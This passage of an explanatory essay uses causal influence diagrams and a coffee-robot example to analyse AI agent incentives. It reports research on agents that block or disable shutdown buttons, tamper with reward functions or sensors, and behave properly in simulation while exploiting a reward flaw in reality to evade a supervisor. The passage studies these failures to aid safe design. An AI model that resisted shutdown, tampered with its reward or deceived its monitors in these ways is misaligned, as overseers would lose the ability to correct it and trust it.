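The robot that thinks blocking is useless expects to lose half its coffees whether or not it blocks the button, so it doesn't give up 0.1 to block it. The robot that thinks nobody presses the button sees no reason to block it. Both leave the button alone, so a designer who had only watched them do this could not tell them apart, but they would react differently to a new option. Suppose the robot can give up 0.2 to lock the door of the room with the button in it, and both robots know that locked doors keep people out. The robot that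 thinks blocking is useless expects 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from locking the door and 0.5 from doing nothing, so it locks the door. The robot that thinks nobody presses the button expects 0.8 from locking the door and 1 from doing nothing, so it leaves the door open.

The robot with no shutdown variable has a simple model in which its decision affects coffee and coffee affects utility. In training it tried both actions, and coffee arrived half the time when it left the shutdown button alone and every time when it blocked the button. Its model is accurate about everything it covers. The model omits shutdown, which lies between the decision and coffee, but it still includes the decision's effect on coffee, so the robot blocks the button, as a fully informed robot would. Omitting a variable prevents this behaviour only if the model also omits the effect that passes through that variable.

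By Ward and colleagues' definition, this robot intends to get the coffee but does not intend to prevent shutdown. A search of its model for shutdown would find nothing, and the path test cannot be applied because shutdown is not a node in the diagram. This could easily be mistaken for a result that rules out the incentive. A test of obedience could also miss the problem. The *ShutdownMod* evaluation (2026) measures whether agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives, so an agent that kept its operator from ever making the request would get full marks.

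### Agents that learn to overlook interruptions

Common learning algorithms can produce both kinds of behaviour. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study agents that learn from reward while something else sometimes replaces their chosen action, as when a supervisor halts a robot. For each algorithm, they draw an influence diagram of the problem it in effect solves. This diagram may differ from the real causal structure.

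A Q-learner ends up acting as if nobody ever interrupted it. After each step, it updates its reward estimate for the action just taken, using the reward it received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. This formula doesn't account for a supervisor who might choose the next action instead. If the supervisor halts a robot in a corridor, the robot's action is recorded as standing still, so the lost time counts against standing still and leaves the estimate for walking on unchanged. Langlois and Everitt prove that if the Q-learner keeps trying every action in every state during training, it learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

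Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that collect more total reward, using no information about how the environment works. They will therefore favour policies that disable an off switch if doing so raises the total. In a grid world where a supervisor may halt the agent unless it first disables its off switch, Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning left the switch alone and evolution strategies disabled it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) also describes an agent that discovers by trial and error that taking a detour to disable its button brings more reward in the long run.

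With another algorithm, Sarsa, a small difference between two versions determines whether the agent disables its off switch. Sarsa values the next state using the next action, which could mean the action the policy chose or the action that took place. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa, which leaves the off switch alone, and the second Empirical Sarsa, which disables it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, interprets such differences as causal assumptions that each algorithm makes about its environment.

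An algorithm that ignores its supervisor's interruptions also ignores damage it does to itself. In a second grid world, the agent can pick up a bottle of whisky, which earns a small reward but gives each of its later moves a high chance of being random. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it.

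Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can change this by changing what the log records. If it records the move the drunken agent chose instead of the one it made, a Q-learner treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid the bottle. By the same reasoning, logging the commands that a halted robot issued would give a Q-learner a reason to disable its off switch, even though the switch and the supervisor would be the same as before.

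In the third environment, an agent evades a supervisor it doesn't represent. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it earns 2 and 3, respectively. When the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent receives a reward of −3.

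Q-learning exploited the flaw in both the simulation and reality, and the supervisor kept catching it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. The search only needed to find that such policies score well, even though the result looks like a plan to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here even though it gets less reward, because its failures make the flaw obvious.

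Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes designing an agent to plan as if its stop button would not stop it. The agent acts and gathers data in the real world, where pressing the button stops it, but it plans with a model in which people can press the button and the agent keeps running. For the coffee robot, leaving the button alone would then be worth 1 and blocking it 0.9.

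Holtman also describes how the design can fail. Suppose that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips considers threatening people who won't help. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better once it has blocked their access to the button. The button is then back on a causal path to utility, through the way people respond. The agent could also damage the button by accident if it has a false belief about what some other action does, since an agent that gives no weight to being stopped has no reason to keep the button working. Innes and colleagues mention a similar possibility, in which an agent leans on a button without knowing the button exists.

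### Button shutdowns and door jams as one variable

In the table of false models, the robot without a shutdown variable did what the designer's graph predicted, but a robot that merges two variables may do something the graph gives it no reason to do.

Change the coffee example so that the designer is happy for people to use the button and pays the robot 1 for a button shutdown, the same as for a coffee. Sometimes a door jams instead, which also stops the robot and earns it nothing. Each happens on a quarter of trips, and never both on one trip. The robot can disable the button for 0.1, in which case coffee arrives on the trips when somebody would have pressed. The true values are

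$$\text{leave: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75,$$
$$\text{disable: } 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.65.$$

Utility depends only on whether the door jams and whether the robot disables the button. The designer can therefore draw an accurate graph with no path from the decision through button shutdown to utility, so the path test rules out an incentive to control button shutdowns.

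The robot, however, has a single variable, "interruption", which covers both events. While the button works, interruptions happen on half of trips and are worth 0.5 on average. The robot knows that disabling the button would cut them to a quarter of trips, so it calculates

$$\text{leave: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75,$$
$$\text{disable: } 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.775.$$

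The robot disables the button. Its mistake is to keep valuing interruptions at their average of 0.5, even though every interruption that remains once the button is disabled is a jam worth 0. Nothing that happened while the button worked would have revealed this mistake, because the robot's estimate for leaving the button alone is exactly right. With the button disabled, the robot will average 0.65 instead of the 0.775 it expected, but whether this shortfall corrects its model depends on how it learns.

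The size of the mistake follows a simple formula. If button shutdowns happen with probability b and jams with probability j, the robot values an interruption at b/(b + j). Ignoring the cost, it therefore expects to gain

$$b\left(1 - \frac{b}{b+j}\right) = \frac{bj}{b+j}$$

by disabling the button, when the true gain is zero. In the example this is 0.125, just more than the cost of 0.1. Without jams it would be zero, and merging the two events would do no harm. If jams happened on half of trips, it would rise to about 0.167. A worse door makes the robot willing to pay more to disable its button, although the two have nothing to do with each other.

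Merging can also hide a real incentive. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for a jam and 0 for a button shutdown, and disabling the button reduces the reward by 0.2. A robot with an accurate model would disable the button, because it expects 0.8 from doing so and 0.75 from leaving it alone. The robot that merges jams and button shutdowns expects only 0.675 from disabling the button, so it leaves it alone.

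### The reward function as part of the world

Similar problems arise with reward, because the program that computes an agent's reward is itself something the agent may be able to affect. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw this program into the diagram. The reward at step t is

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ holds the parameters of the reward function in use at that step. An action can then raise the reward by two routes. The designer wants the agent to use the path action → state → reward. The path action → parameters → reward goes through the reward function itself, so by the path test an instrumental control incentive on the parameters is possible.

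Their example is a grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two parameters, each either −1 or +1, set how much reward the agent gets for each rock and each diamond there. At the start the parameters are wrong and favour rocks. A user will correct them unless the agent walks around the user. Each parameter also has a square on the grid, and the agent can flip the parameter's sign by stepping on that square. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent does best by setting both parameters to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it gets a reward of 2, whereas the intended reward function would have given 0.

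A second diagram covers tampering with the reward function's observations. It adds a node for the relation between the world and the observations, giving the path action → relation → observation → reward. In the grid version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real diamonds.

Both diagrams depend on the designer's labels. Everitt and colleagues note that a plain description of states, actions and rewards is not enough to identify reward-function tampering, because someone first has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function. An agent may not make that interpretation. It may model two squares on the floor only as squares that lead to more reward when it steps on them. Such an agent tampers with its reward function without having a variable for it, much as the robot with no shutdown variable blocks its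 button.

One proposed remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by flipping a parameter, since it won't use the new function to score its plan. But its behavior depends on what it assumes about its later choices. If it expects to follow whatever reward function is in force at the time, it has a reason to preserve the current one, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current function will govern all its later choices, it neither avoids the user nor flips the squares, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

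Like Holtman's agent, this second agent works from a deliberately false picture of its own future. It also has a similar weakness, because Everitt and colleagues have to assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the reward function and treat the agent accordingly, the agent may have a reason to change it.

The remedy also requires a separate reward function that the agent can hold fixed while it imagines different futures. An agent that plans by running its reward program on simulated states has such a function, but an agent that has only learned from experience which actions lead to reward does not, because its predictions already include whatever happens after it steps on the squares.

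To deal with false observations, Everitt and colleagues consider computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent would then gain nothing from a taped-up picture of a diamond if it knew it was a picture. This works only if the agent's beliefs distinguish diamonds from pictures of diamonds. Training a model to predict observations favors that distinction only if some later observation could reveal the difference. In their grid, a later observation can reveal it because the agent can clear its lens and look again.

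### When success and its measurement never came apart

Suppose the coffee robot now gets its reward from a sensor on the desk, which reads 1 when it detects a cup. During training the robot only brings full cups and the sensor works perfectly, so in every training observation there is coffee on the desk exactly when the sensor reads 1.

One robot might represent the coffee and the reading separately, with an arrow from the coffee to the reading. It can work out that an empty cup would produce the reading without the coffee. Whether it would then use an empty cup depends on whether it values the coffee or the reading, and if the designer knows which, the designer can predict the robot's behaviour.

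Another robot has a single variable for success. For simplicity, suppose that it scores success as

$$wM + (1 - w)C,$$

where M is the sensor reading, C is 1 if there is coffee and 0 if not, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. On every training trip M equals C, so the score equals C whatever w is. Robots with different weights would make the same predictions, take the same actions and earn the same rewards throughout training.

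After training, the robot finds some empty cups. Bringing coffee takes 0.1 units of effort, and putting an empty cup on the sensor takes 0.05.

| Weight on the reading | Bring coffee | Use an empty cup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −0.05 | coffee |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | coffee |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | empty cup |

The robot cheats if w is above 0.95, but over most of this range it brings coffee, so merging success with its measurement doesn't make cheating inevitable. The training data don't determine w, which depends on other things, such as which features the network found easiest to learn. The data also don't determine whether the robot with separate variables values success or its measurement, since both fitted its reward equally well.

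Including empty cups in training helps only if the designer checks the desk in person and enters the reward by hand. If the sensor still determines the reward, empty cups make matters worse, because the robot gets 1 for an empty cup and learns to follow the reading. Entering the reward by hand rules out the hypothesis that only the sensor matters. But the number the designer enters is now a measurement too, and it has always matched whether there was coffee, so training can't show whether the coffee or the number matters.

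Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make this argument in general form in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. The data therefore allow this conclusion, but whether a trained system reaches it also depends on what the system finds plausible before it sees the data.

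Varied training can still rule out some mistakes. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the far end of the level. An agent trained on the normal levels ran to the end and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin. Varying the coin's position during training separated it from the end of the level, but neither agent's training separated the coin from the reward for collecting it.

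What an agent can do during training also matters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent that wants a high reward figure in its log files. The training process uses its own copy of the reward, so editing the logs would not help the agent's motivation survive training. But if the agent can't edit the logs, its best way to raise the figure is to pass the tests, which raises both copies. Training then reinforces this motivation just as it would reinforce wanting the reward itself, and the two motivations lead to different behavior only when the agent gains access to the logs.

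A designer who draws coffee and the sensor reading as separate nodes can apply the path test to each. If the robot's model merges them into one node, "success", the only path runs from its decision through that node to utility. The designer can then tell that the robot may have an incentive to control success, but not whether it would do so by bringing coffee or by fooling the sensor.

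## Which incentive conclusions survive a simplified or mistaken graph

The path test either rules out an instrumental control incentive or shows that one is possible. Any graph small enough to draw leaves things out, and many contain mistakes, so a designer needs to know which errors can overturn which result.

The table compares a graph containing one kind of error with an accurate graph, which matches either the world or the agent's model, depending on the question.

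| Error in the graph | "No incentive" | "Possible incentive" |
|---|---|---|
| an extra arrow | still right | may be a false alarm |
| a missing arrow | may be wrong | still right |
| an intermediate variable left out, with its parents joined to its children | still right | still right |
| two variables merged, with all their arrows kept | still right | may be a false alarm |
| some values of a variable merged, with the arrows redrawn to fit | may be wrong | still right |

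### Extra and missing arrows

Adding an arrow to a graph leaves all its existing paths in place. So if a graph with an extra arrow has no path from the decision through X to utility, the accurate graph has none either. But the extra arrow can create a path that the accurate graph lacks. Suppose the coffee robot's designer wrongly thinks that people are less likely to reach for a blocked button, and draws an arrow from the robot's decision to the button press. The press now lies on a path to utility, so the test shows a possible incentive to control it. This is a false alarm, because the robot's choice doesn't affect whether anybody presses the button.

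A missing arrow can instead hide an incentive. If the designer believes that nothing can block the button, and so draws no arrow from the decision to shutdown, the test finds no incentive on shutdown. The robot would still gain 0.5 through its effect on shutdown. The same error occurs with the robot that blocks a dead button. The designer's graph describes the world correctly without the arrow, but the robot's model still includes it.

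Mistakes about what the agent observes can't affect this test, because a directed path that starts at the decision never returns to it. They can affect the test for response incentives, where even an extra arrow can hide an incentive. Suppose the robot sees the button only through a camera, and blocks the button when the image shows somebody reaching out. The designer wrongly draws a second information link, straight from the press to the decision. In that graph, the image adds nothing to what the robot knows from the press, so the test deletes the link from the image to the decision. The test then shows no response incentive on the image, although the robot's decision actually depends entirely on it.

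### Leaving out an intermediate variable

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, remove a variable from a causal graph by deleting it and drawing an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. This replaces every path A → M → B through the removed variable M with A → B, and adds no other arrows. Each remaining variable therefore lies on a path from decision to utility exactly when it did in the full graph.

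Removing shutdown from the coffee diagram in this way leaves decision → coffee → utility, with another arrow from the press to coffee. The test still finds a possible incentive on coffee and none on the press, but it can no longer be applied to shutdown. If the designer erases shutdown and forgets to join the decision to coffee, the error is a different one, a missing arrow.

Englberger and Dhami don't allow deleting a variable with arrows to two or more others, because those others would then share a cause that is missing from the graph. The path test still works when a common cause is hidden. If no path runs from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, whether or not X is correlated with something else.

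It can make the test for response incentives give the wrong answer, however. Suppose the robot makes half its trips in the evening, when the corridor lights are on and somebody presses the button 95% of the time. In the daytime the lights are off and somebody presses it 5% of the time. A graph without the time of day shows no connection between the lights and the press, so the test discards the lights as uninformative. But a robot that blocks the button only when the lights are on averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.925, which is more than the 0.9 it gets by always blocking.

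### Merging two variables into one

Causal inference researchers have studied merged graphs because few people can draw every arrow in an economy or a brain. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard rule, which draws an arrow from one cluster of variables to another if any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. Merging under this rule can't destroy a path from the decision to utility, because each arrow on the path either becomes an arrow between clusters or disappears inside one, and the remaining arrows still lead from the decision to utility.

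However, merging variables can create a false path. Suppose the decision affects X₁, and X₂ affects utility, but X₁ and X₂ have no effect on each other. Neither variable lies on a path from decision to utility, but merging them into X creates the path decision → X → utility. For example, suppose blocking the button scratches the robot's casing, and a broken antenna on the casing would stop the robot from finding the desk. A designer who draws a single node for "condition of the casing" will find a possible incentive to control it, although the robot can affect only the scratches and only the antenna affects utility.

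The recommender system that earns reward for predicted clicks is a more serious example. Its designers' diagram has one node for the user's original opinions, which determine the model that predicts clicks, and another for the user's later opinions, which the posts affect. Merging these nodes into "the user's opinions" restores the path that the redesign removed, from posts through opinions and the model to predicted clicks.

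This merged graph also contains a loop. The recommender consults the model when it chooses posts, so opinions affect the model, the model affects the posts, and the posts affect opinions. Anand and colleagues (2023) rule out merges that create loops. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, likewise call a clustering admissible only if the clusters can still be put in causal order. Yvernes and colleagues extend Anand and colleagues' framework but drop the restriction. Everitt and colleagues proved the path test only for graphs without loops. However, a merged graph with a loop still contains every real path, so if it has no route from the decision through X to utility, even counting routes that visit a node twice, there is no incentive on any variable inside X.

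Most of this research instead concerns whether one can calculate an intervention's effect from observational data alone. Its results follow the same one-sided pattern. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) shows that if merging creates no loops, any effect one can calculate from the merged graph is also calculable from the original. However, merging can make a calculable effect look incalculable. In both fields, one can trust the conclusions that hold for every detailed graph the merged one could represent.

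The path test on a merged graph is sometimes too cautious even by that standard. Yvernes and colleagues give an example in which a path connects two clusters, but no detailed graph that fits the clusters has a directed path between two of their members, A₁ and C₁. One can therefore rule out that connection without knowing the true detailed graph, but searching only for paths between clusters would miss this.

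Some merges are harmless. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) starts from the idea that information flows through a group of variables and that the group's inner structure often doesn't matter. For the path test, a merge is harmless if every member that receives an arrow from outside the group leads to every member that sends one out. Any path through the merged node then corresponds to a real path. The scratches and the antenna fail this condition, because scratching the casing doesn't affect the antenna.

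The agent can also merge variables that the designer keeps apart. Its model then contains a causal path that doesn't exist, and the agent acts on it. This is why the robot that treated button shutdowns and door jams as one variable disabled the button, even though the designer's accurate graph showed no incentive to do so. A finding of "no incentive" therefore predicts behaviour only if the designer's graph includes every path the agent believes in. A more detailed and accurate graph can be worse for this purpose than a crude one, because it may leave out a false path that the agent believes in.

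### Merging the values of a variable

A designer can also simplify a graph by recording a variable less finely. Suppose that when somebody presses the button, the robot can stop at once or finish its delivery first. Preparing to finish first lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 per trip, and somebody presses the button on half of trips, so the average reward is 0.5 for stopping at once and 0.9 for finishing first. The designer's log records only whether the robot shut down at any point during each trip, so the entry is "yes" on half of trips whichever option the robot chooses.

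The robot gains by controlling *when* it shuts down, but a designer who checks the log finds that the robot's decision doesn't affect whether it shuts down. The designer therefore draws no arrow from the decision to shutdown and wrongly concludes that the robot has no incentive to control shutdown. Merging the values "before delivery" and "after delivery" into "yes" has removed a real path, which merging two whole variables can't do. The designer could have avoided this by keeping the detailed variable's arrows when simplifying its values.

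The theory of causal abstraction gives a condition for when such a simplification is safe. Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a version in 2017, and Beckers and Halpern tightened it in 2019. Englberger and Dhami state it for models with probabilities as

$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tilde{b} \mid do(a)) = P_{\text{simple}}(\tilde{b} \mid do(\tilde{a})),$$

where a is a detailed setting of one variable, ã is the simplified value it belongs to, and b̃ is a simplified outcome. On the left, one intervenes in the detailed model and then simplifies the result. On the right, one simplifies the intervention first and works out its result in the simple model. The two must agree for every detailed setting a.

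Since the right-hand side contains only ã, all the detailed settings that share a simplified value must have the same effect. The robot's log fails this condition. The simple model makes only one prediction for "shutdown = yes", but a forced shutdown stops the coffee from arriving only if it happens before delivery.

Total cholesterol is a common example of the same failure. It is mostly the sum of two components, LDL and HDL. On the traditional medical account, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 depends on which component rises. Suppose a treatment-planning system earns reward for preventing heart attacks, and can prescribe a drug that lowers LDL by 20 and raises HDL by 20. The total stays the same, so a graph that includes only the total has no arrow from the prescription to cholesterol. The path test would find no incentive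 to control cholesterol, even though the system earns its reward by controlling the two components.

Adding the components together involves two simplifications. The first treats the pair (LDL, HDL) as one variable, which keeps every path. The second treats all pairs with the same sum as one value, which loses the path. Xia and Bareinboim separate these steps in an example about diet, which first groups carbohydrate, fat and protein and then replaces them with calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat both come to 36 calories. The replacement is sound for predicting body mass only if the source of the calories makes no difference.

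A simplification can pass the matching test and still be useless. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that a model with one variable that takes only one value passes perfectly, since it makes no predictions that could be wrong. They therefore add a penalty for lost information. They also measure a simplification's error as the largest distance between the two sides of the matching condition over all the interventions considered. In their toy model, the probability of lung cancer is 0.62 for smokers and 0.12 for everyone else. A simple model that put these at 0.7 and 0.2 would have an error of about 0.077, where 0 is a perfect match.

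In Rubenstein and colleagues' version, the two models have to match only for a chosen set of interventions. To read incentives from the simple model, a designer should include in that set everything the agent can do, as well as interventions on the variable whose incentive is being assessed. Even then, the simple model may get the size of an incentive wrong, because instrumental control incentives are defined counterfactually, and models that match on interventions can differ on counterfactuals. Xia and Bareinboim define consistency separately for interventions and counterfactuals.

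### Different diagrams that fit the same data

Watching an agent, even for a long time, may not reveal that a diagram is missing an arrow. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams, one with an arrow from X to utility and one without it. Whatever policy the agent follows, both diagrams give the same joint distribution, meaning they assign the same probability to each combination of values. If X does affect utility, then X has value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but only the diagram with the arrow shows this.

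For example, suppose somebody presses the coffee robot's shutdown button on every trip. If the robot blocks the button, it stays on and the coffee arrives; otherwise it shuts down and no coffee arrives. One explanation is that the robot has to be on to carry the coffee. Another is that the lever that blocks the button also starts a conveyor belt, which carries the coffee whether or not the robot is on. The robot has an incentive to control shutdown only under the first explanation. Nobody could tell from records of its decisions, shutdowns and deliveries which explanation is right, even if the robot had chosen at random whether to block the button. To find out, somebody would have to let the robot block the button, switch it off anyway, and see whether the coffee comes.

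Everitt and colleagues also compare two diagrams that differ only in the direction of the arrow between variables X and Y. Again, both diagrams have the same distributions under every policy, but Y can have a response incentive or value of control only if the arrow runs from Y to X. Older definitions of a causal influence diagram accept both diagrams in each pair, so they are too loose to determine which incentives are present.

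*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves a related result about the incentives an institution gives the people it assesses. In the paper's example, a company screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but they are gaming the screen if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. Either explanation would produce a correlation between contributions and skill.

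Their proof assumes a procedure that can always design a screen that makes people improve, or else report that no such screen exists. Suppose two variables, X and Y, are directly linked, but nobody knows which causes the other. The designer asks the procedure for a screen that improves Y when people can change only X. If the procedure finds one, X causes Y, and if it reports failure, Y causes X. One request for each link therefore reveals the direction of every arrow in the graph. Since observational data can't generally reveal these directions, anyone who can reliably design such screens must already have causal knowledge or acquire it while designing them.

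The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average. This can fail, for instance if the effect is the cause multiplied by random noise that averages zero. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent's incentive to control a variable. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, cite the theorem as showing that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, and leave other kinds of incentive to future work. For instrumental control incentives, the pair of diagrams in the appendix already shows that a causal model is needed, at least when the only evidence is what happens under different policies.

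### Which variable is the decision

The path test starts from a decision node, and the choice of variables can change which node that is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. To test this definition by experiment, the paper pairs each variable with a "mechanism" variable that controls how the original variable depends on its parents.

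The simplest example is a mouse that steps left or right on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. An experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left, or makes the mouse slip more often than not, and lets it learn about the change over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing the other direction, but it won't adapt if its steps have no effect on anything. The algorithm labels the step a decision because the mouse adapts only when the step has effects. It labels the cheese a utility because the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even when getting it has no further consequences. The mouse's position is only a means to the cheese, so the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

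Kenton and colleagues then apply the method to a thermometer, with three variables: the blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct.

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

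All three graphs are reasonable. The designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings, but one can also say that somebody decided what kind of thermometer to make. In the full graph, the designer could have an incentive to control the thermometer, by the path test. Without the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, so one can no longer ask whether the designer has an incentive to control it. The rule for leaving out an intermediate variable therefore doesn't extend to the decision or the utility.

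A poor choice of decision node can hide an important incentive in a learning system. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. In a seemingly reasonable diagram that doesn't treat the actor as an agent, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's output to the critic's utility. The path test would therefore find no incentive on either, although the system as a whole is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues credit the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with raising this problem. Their algorithm finds two agents, so the single-agent test doesn't apply. But a coarser diagram, which keeps only some of the variables and treats the system as one agent, correctly shows a possible incentive on both the state and the reward.

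The algorithm still depends partly on the designer's judgement. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method doesn't define which variables count as mechanisms. A designer can draw the same variables in the mouse's situation as mechanisms or as ordinary nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings, although both are essentially the same causal model.

### How far the designers' own knowledge helps

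Everitt and colleagues argue in defence that designers know much of the causal structure because they built it. This defence is strongest for absent arrows, which the test depends on most to find "no incentive", because a program's code can show that an arrow is absent. For example, if the function that computes reward doesn't take the user's opinions as an input, there is no direct arrow from those opinions to reward.

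The way people build and train a system can still create an indirect route. Kenton and colleagues show this with the recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. If its designers trained the model of the user on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions, and training would give the recommender a different policy. By their definition of an agent, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a model obtained differently, but their diagram looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the path test only when no mechanism other than the agent's policy responds to changes in other mechanisms. The diagram doesn't show whether this condition holds, but a recommender's designers can usually check because they know where their training data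 came from.

The actor-critic case is a stronger objection to the defence, because people who had built every component could still draw the wrong diagram. A designer can also know how the system works in the world without knowing which arrows are in the agent's model.

Because extra arrows cause only false alarms, a cautious designer can draw every arrow that might exist. But in a graph with every possible arrow, each variable that comes after the decision and before utility lies on a path between them, so the test can rule out an incentive only for variables that come before the decision. To rule out more, the designer has to justify omitting particular arrows, using evidence from the code, physical barriers, or experiments that change one variable while holding the decision fixed.

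### How large an error leaves the choice unchanged

An agent with a false model can still choose the best option. Let g be the gap between the true expected utilities of the best option and the second best. If the agent's estimate of each option's expected utility is off by less than g/2, it still chooses the best one, because its estimate for that option stays above the midpoint between the top two true values and its estimates for all the others stay below it.

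In the original coffee example, blocking the button is worth 0.9 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. The robot therefore blocks the button as long as it misjudges each option by less than 0.2, which is half the gap. At exactly 0.2, it could value both at 0.7 and be indifferent. This holds whether the errors come from a missing arrow, a merged variable or a wrong probability. The robot that thought blocking was useless undervalued it by 0.5, and the robot that thought nobody pressed the button overvalued leaving it alone by 0.5, so both were well outside the margin. The robot with no shutdown variable valued both options correctly and blocked the button.

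An agent whose error exceeds the margin may still choose correctly. A robot that puts the chance of a press at 0.2 values leaving the button alone at 0.8, which is 0.3 too high, but it still prefers to block. Errors that raise or lower the value of every option equally never change the choice, because it depends only on the differences between those values.

The margin can also be very small. If blocking the button reduces utility by 0.49, its expected utility is 0.51, compared with 0.5 for leaving the button alone, and an error of 0.005 in each estimate could reverse the choice. To calculate the margin, a designer needs the true expected utilities, which the path test was meant to make unnecessary. The bound also covers only the options included in the calculation, so it may not hold if the robot discovers that it can lock the door.

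Within the margin, the robot makes the same choice as a perfectly informed robot and earns the same reward on average, so comparing their rewards alone would not reveal even a large difference between their models.

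## How closely a competent agent's causal model must match its environment

An agent with a false model can choose well in one environment but badly after the environment changes. The coffee robot with no variable for shutdown chose as well as a fully informed robot, because it was right about how blocking the button affected coffee. Suppose an operator now switches the robot off by remote control on every trip. The robot can no longer deliver coffee, so leaving the button alone is worth 0 and blocking it is worth −0.1. The robot still predicts that it will deliver coffee if it blocks the button, so it blocks. A robot that had a variable for shutdown and knew about the remote control would leave the button alone and avoid the 0.1 loss.

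An agent that chose well after every change in its environment would seem to need a correct causal model. If so, a designer with an accurate graph could predict a capable agent without looking inside it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that a theorem published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970 shows only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as always doing the same thing. The theorem therefore does not prove that any good controller of a system must contain a model of it, although many people read it that way.

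### What Richens and Everitt assume

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result from three premises about the task, the changes the agent must cope with, and how well it must perform.

The task is a causal influence diagram with one decision node and one utility node. Each chance variable has finitely many values, and the diagram includes all common causes of these variables, though the agent may observe only some of them. The decision must not influence any chance variable that influences utility. The best policy must also depend on what the environment is like, because if one policy were always best, the agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.

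The changes are "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Such a rule can hold the variable at one value, add 2 to it, or swap yes and no. An experimenter can also mix interventions, making one with probability q and another the rest of the time. The agent has to cope with every mixture of interventions on every chance variable, and with losing some of its observations. It is told which change has occurred, but gets no further training. Telling the agent about the change makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones.

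The last premise limits the agent's regret, δ, which is the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. If δ is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that leads to utility. If δ is small, they determine an approximate model, in which the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ and weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

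For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

### How a change of decision reveals a probability

An invented example shows how the proof works. A robot guesses whether somebody will press its shutdown button on the next trip, and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The guess affects nothing else. The corridor lights are on for half of the trips. Somebody presses the button on 80% of the trips when the lights are on, and never when the lights are off. Perhaps people need the light to find the button, or perhaps the people who come to press it turn on the lights first.

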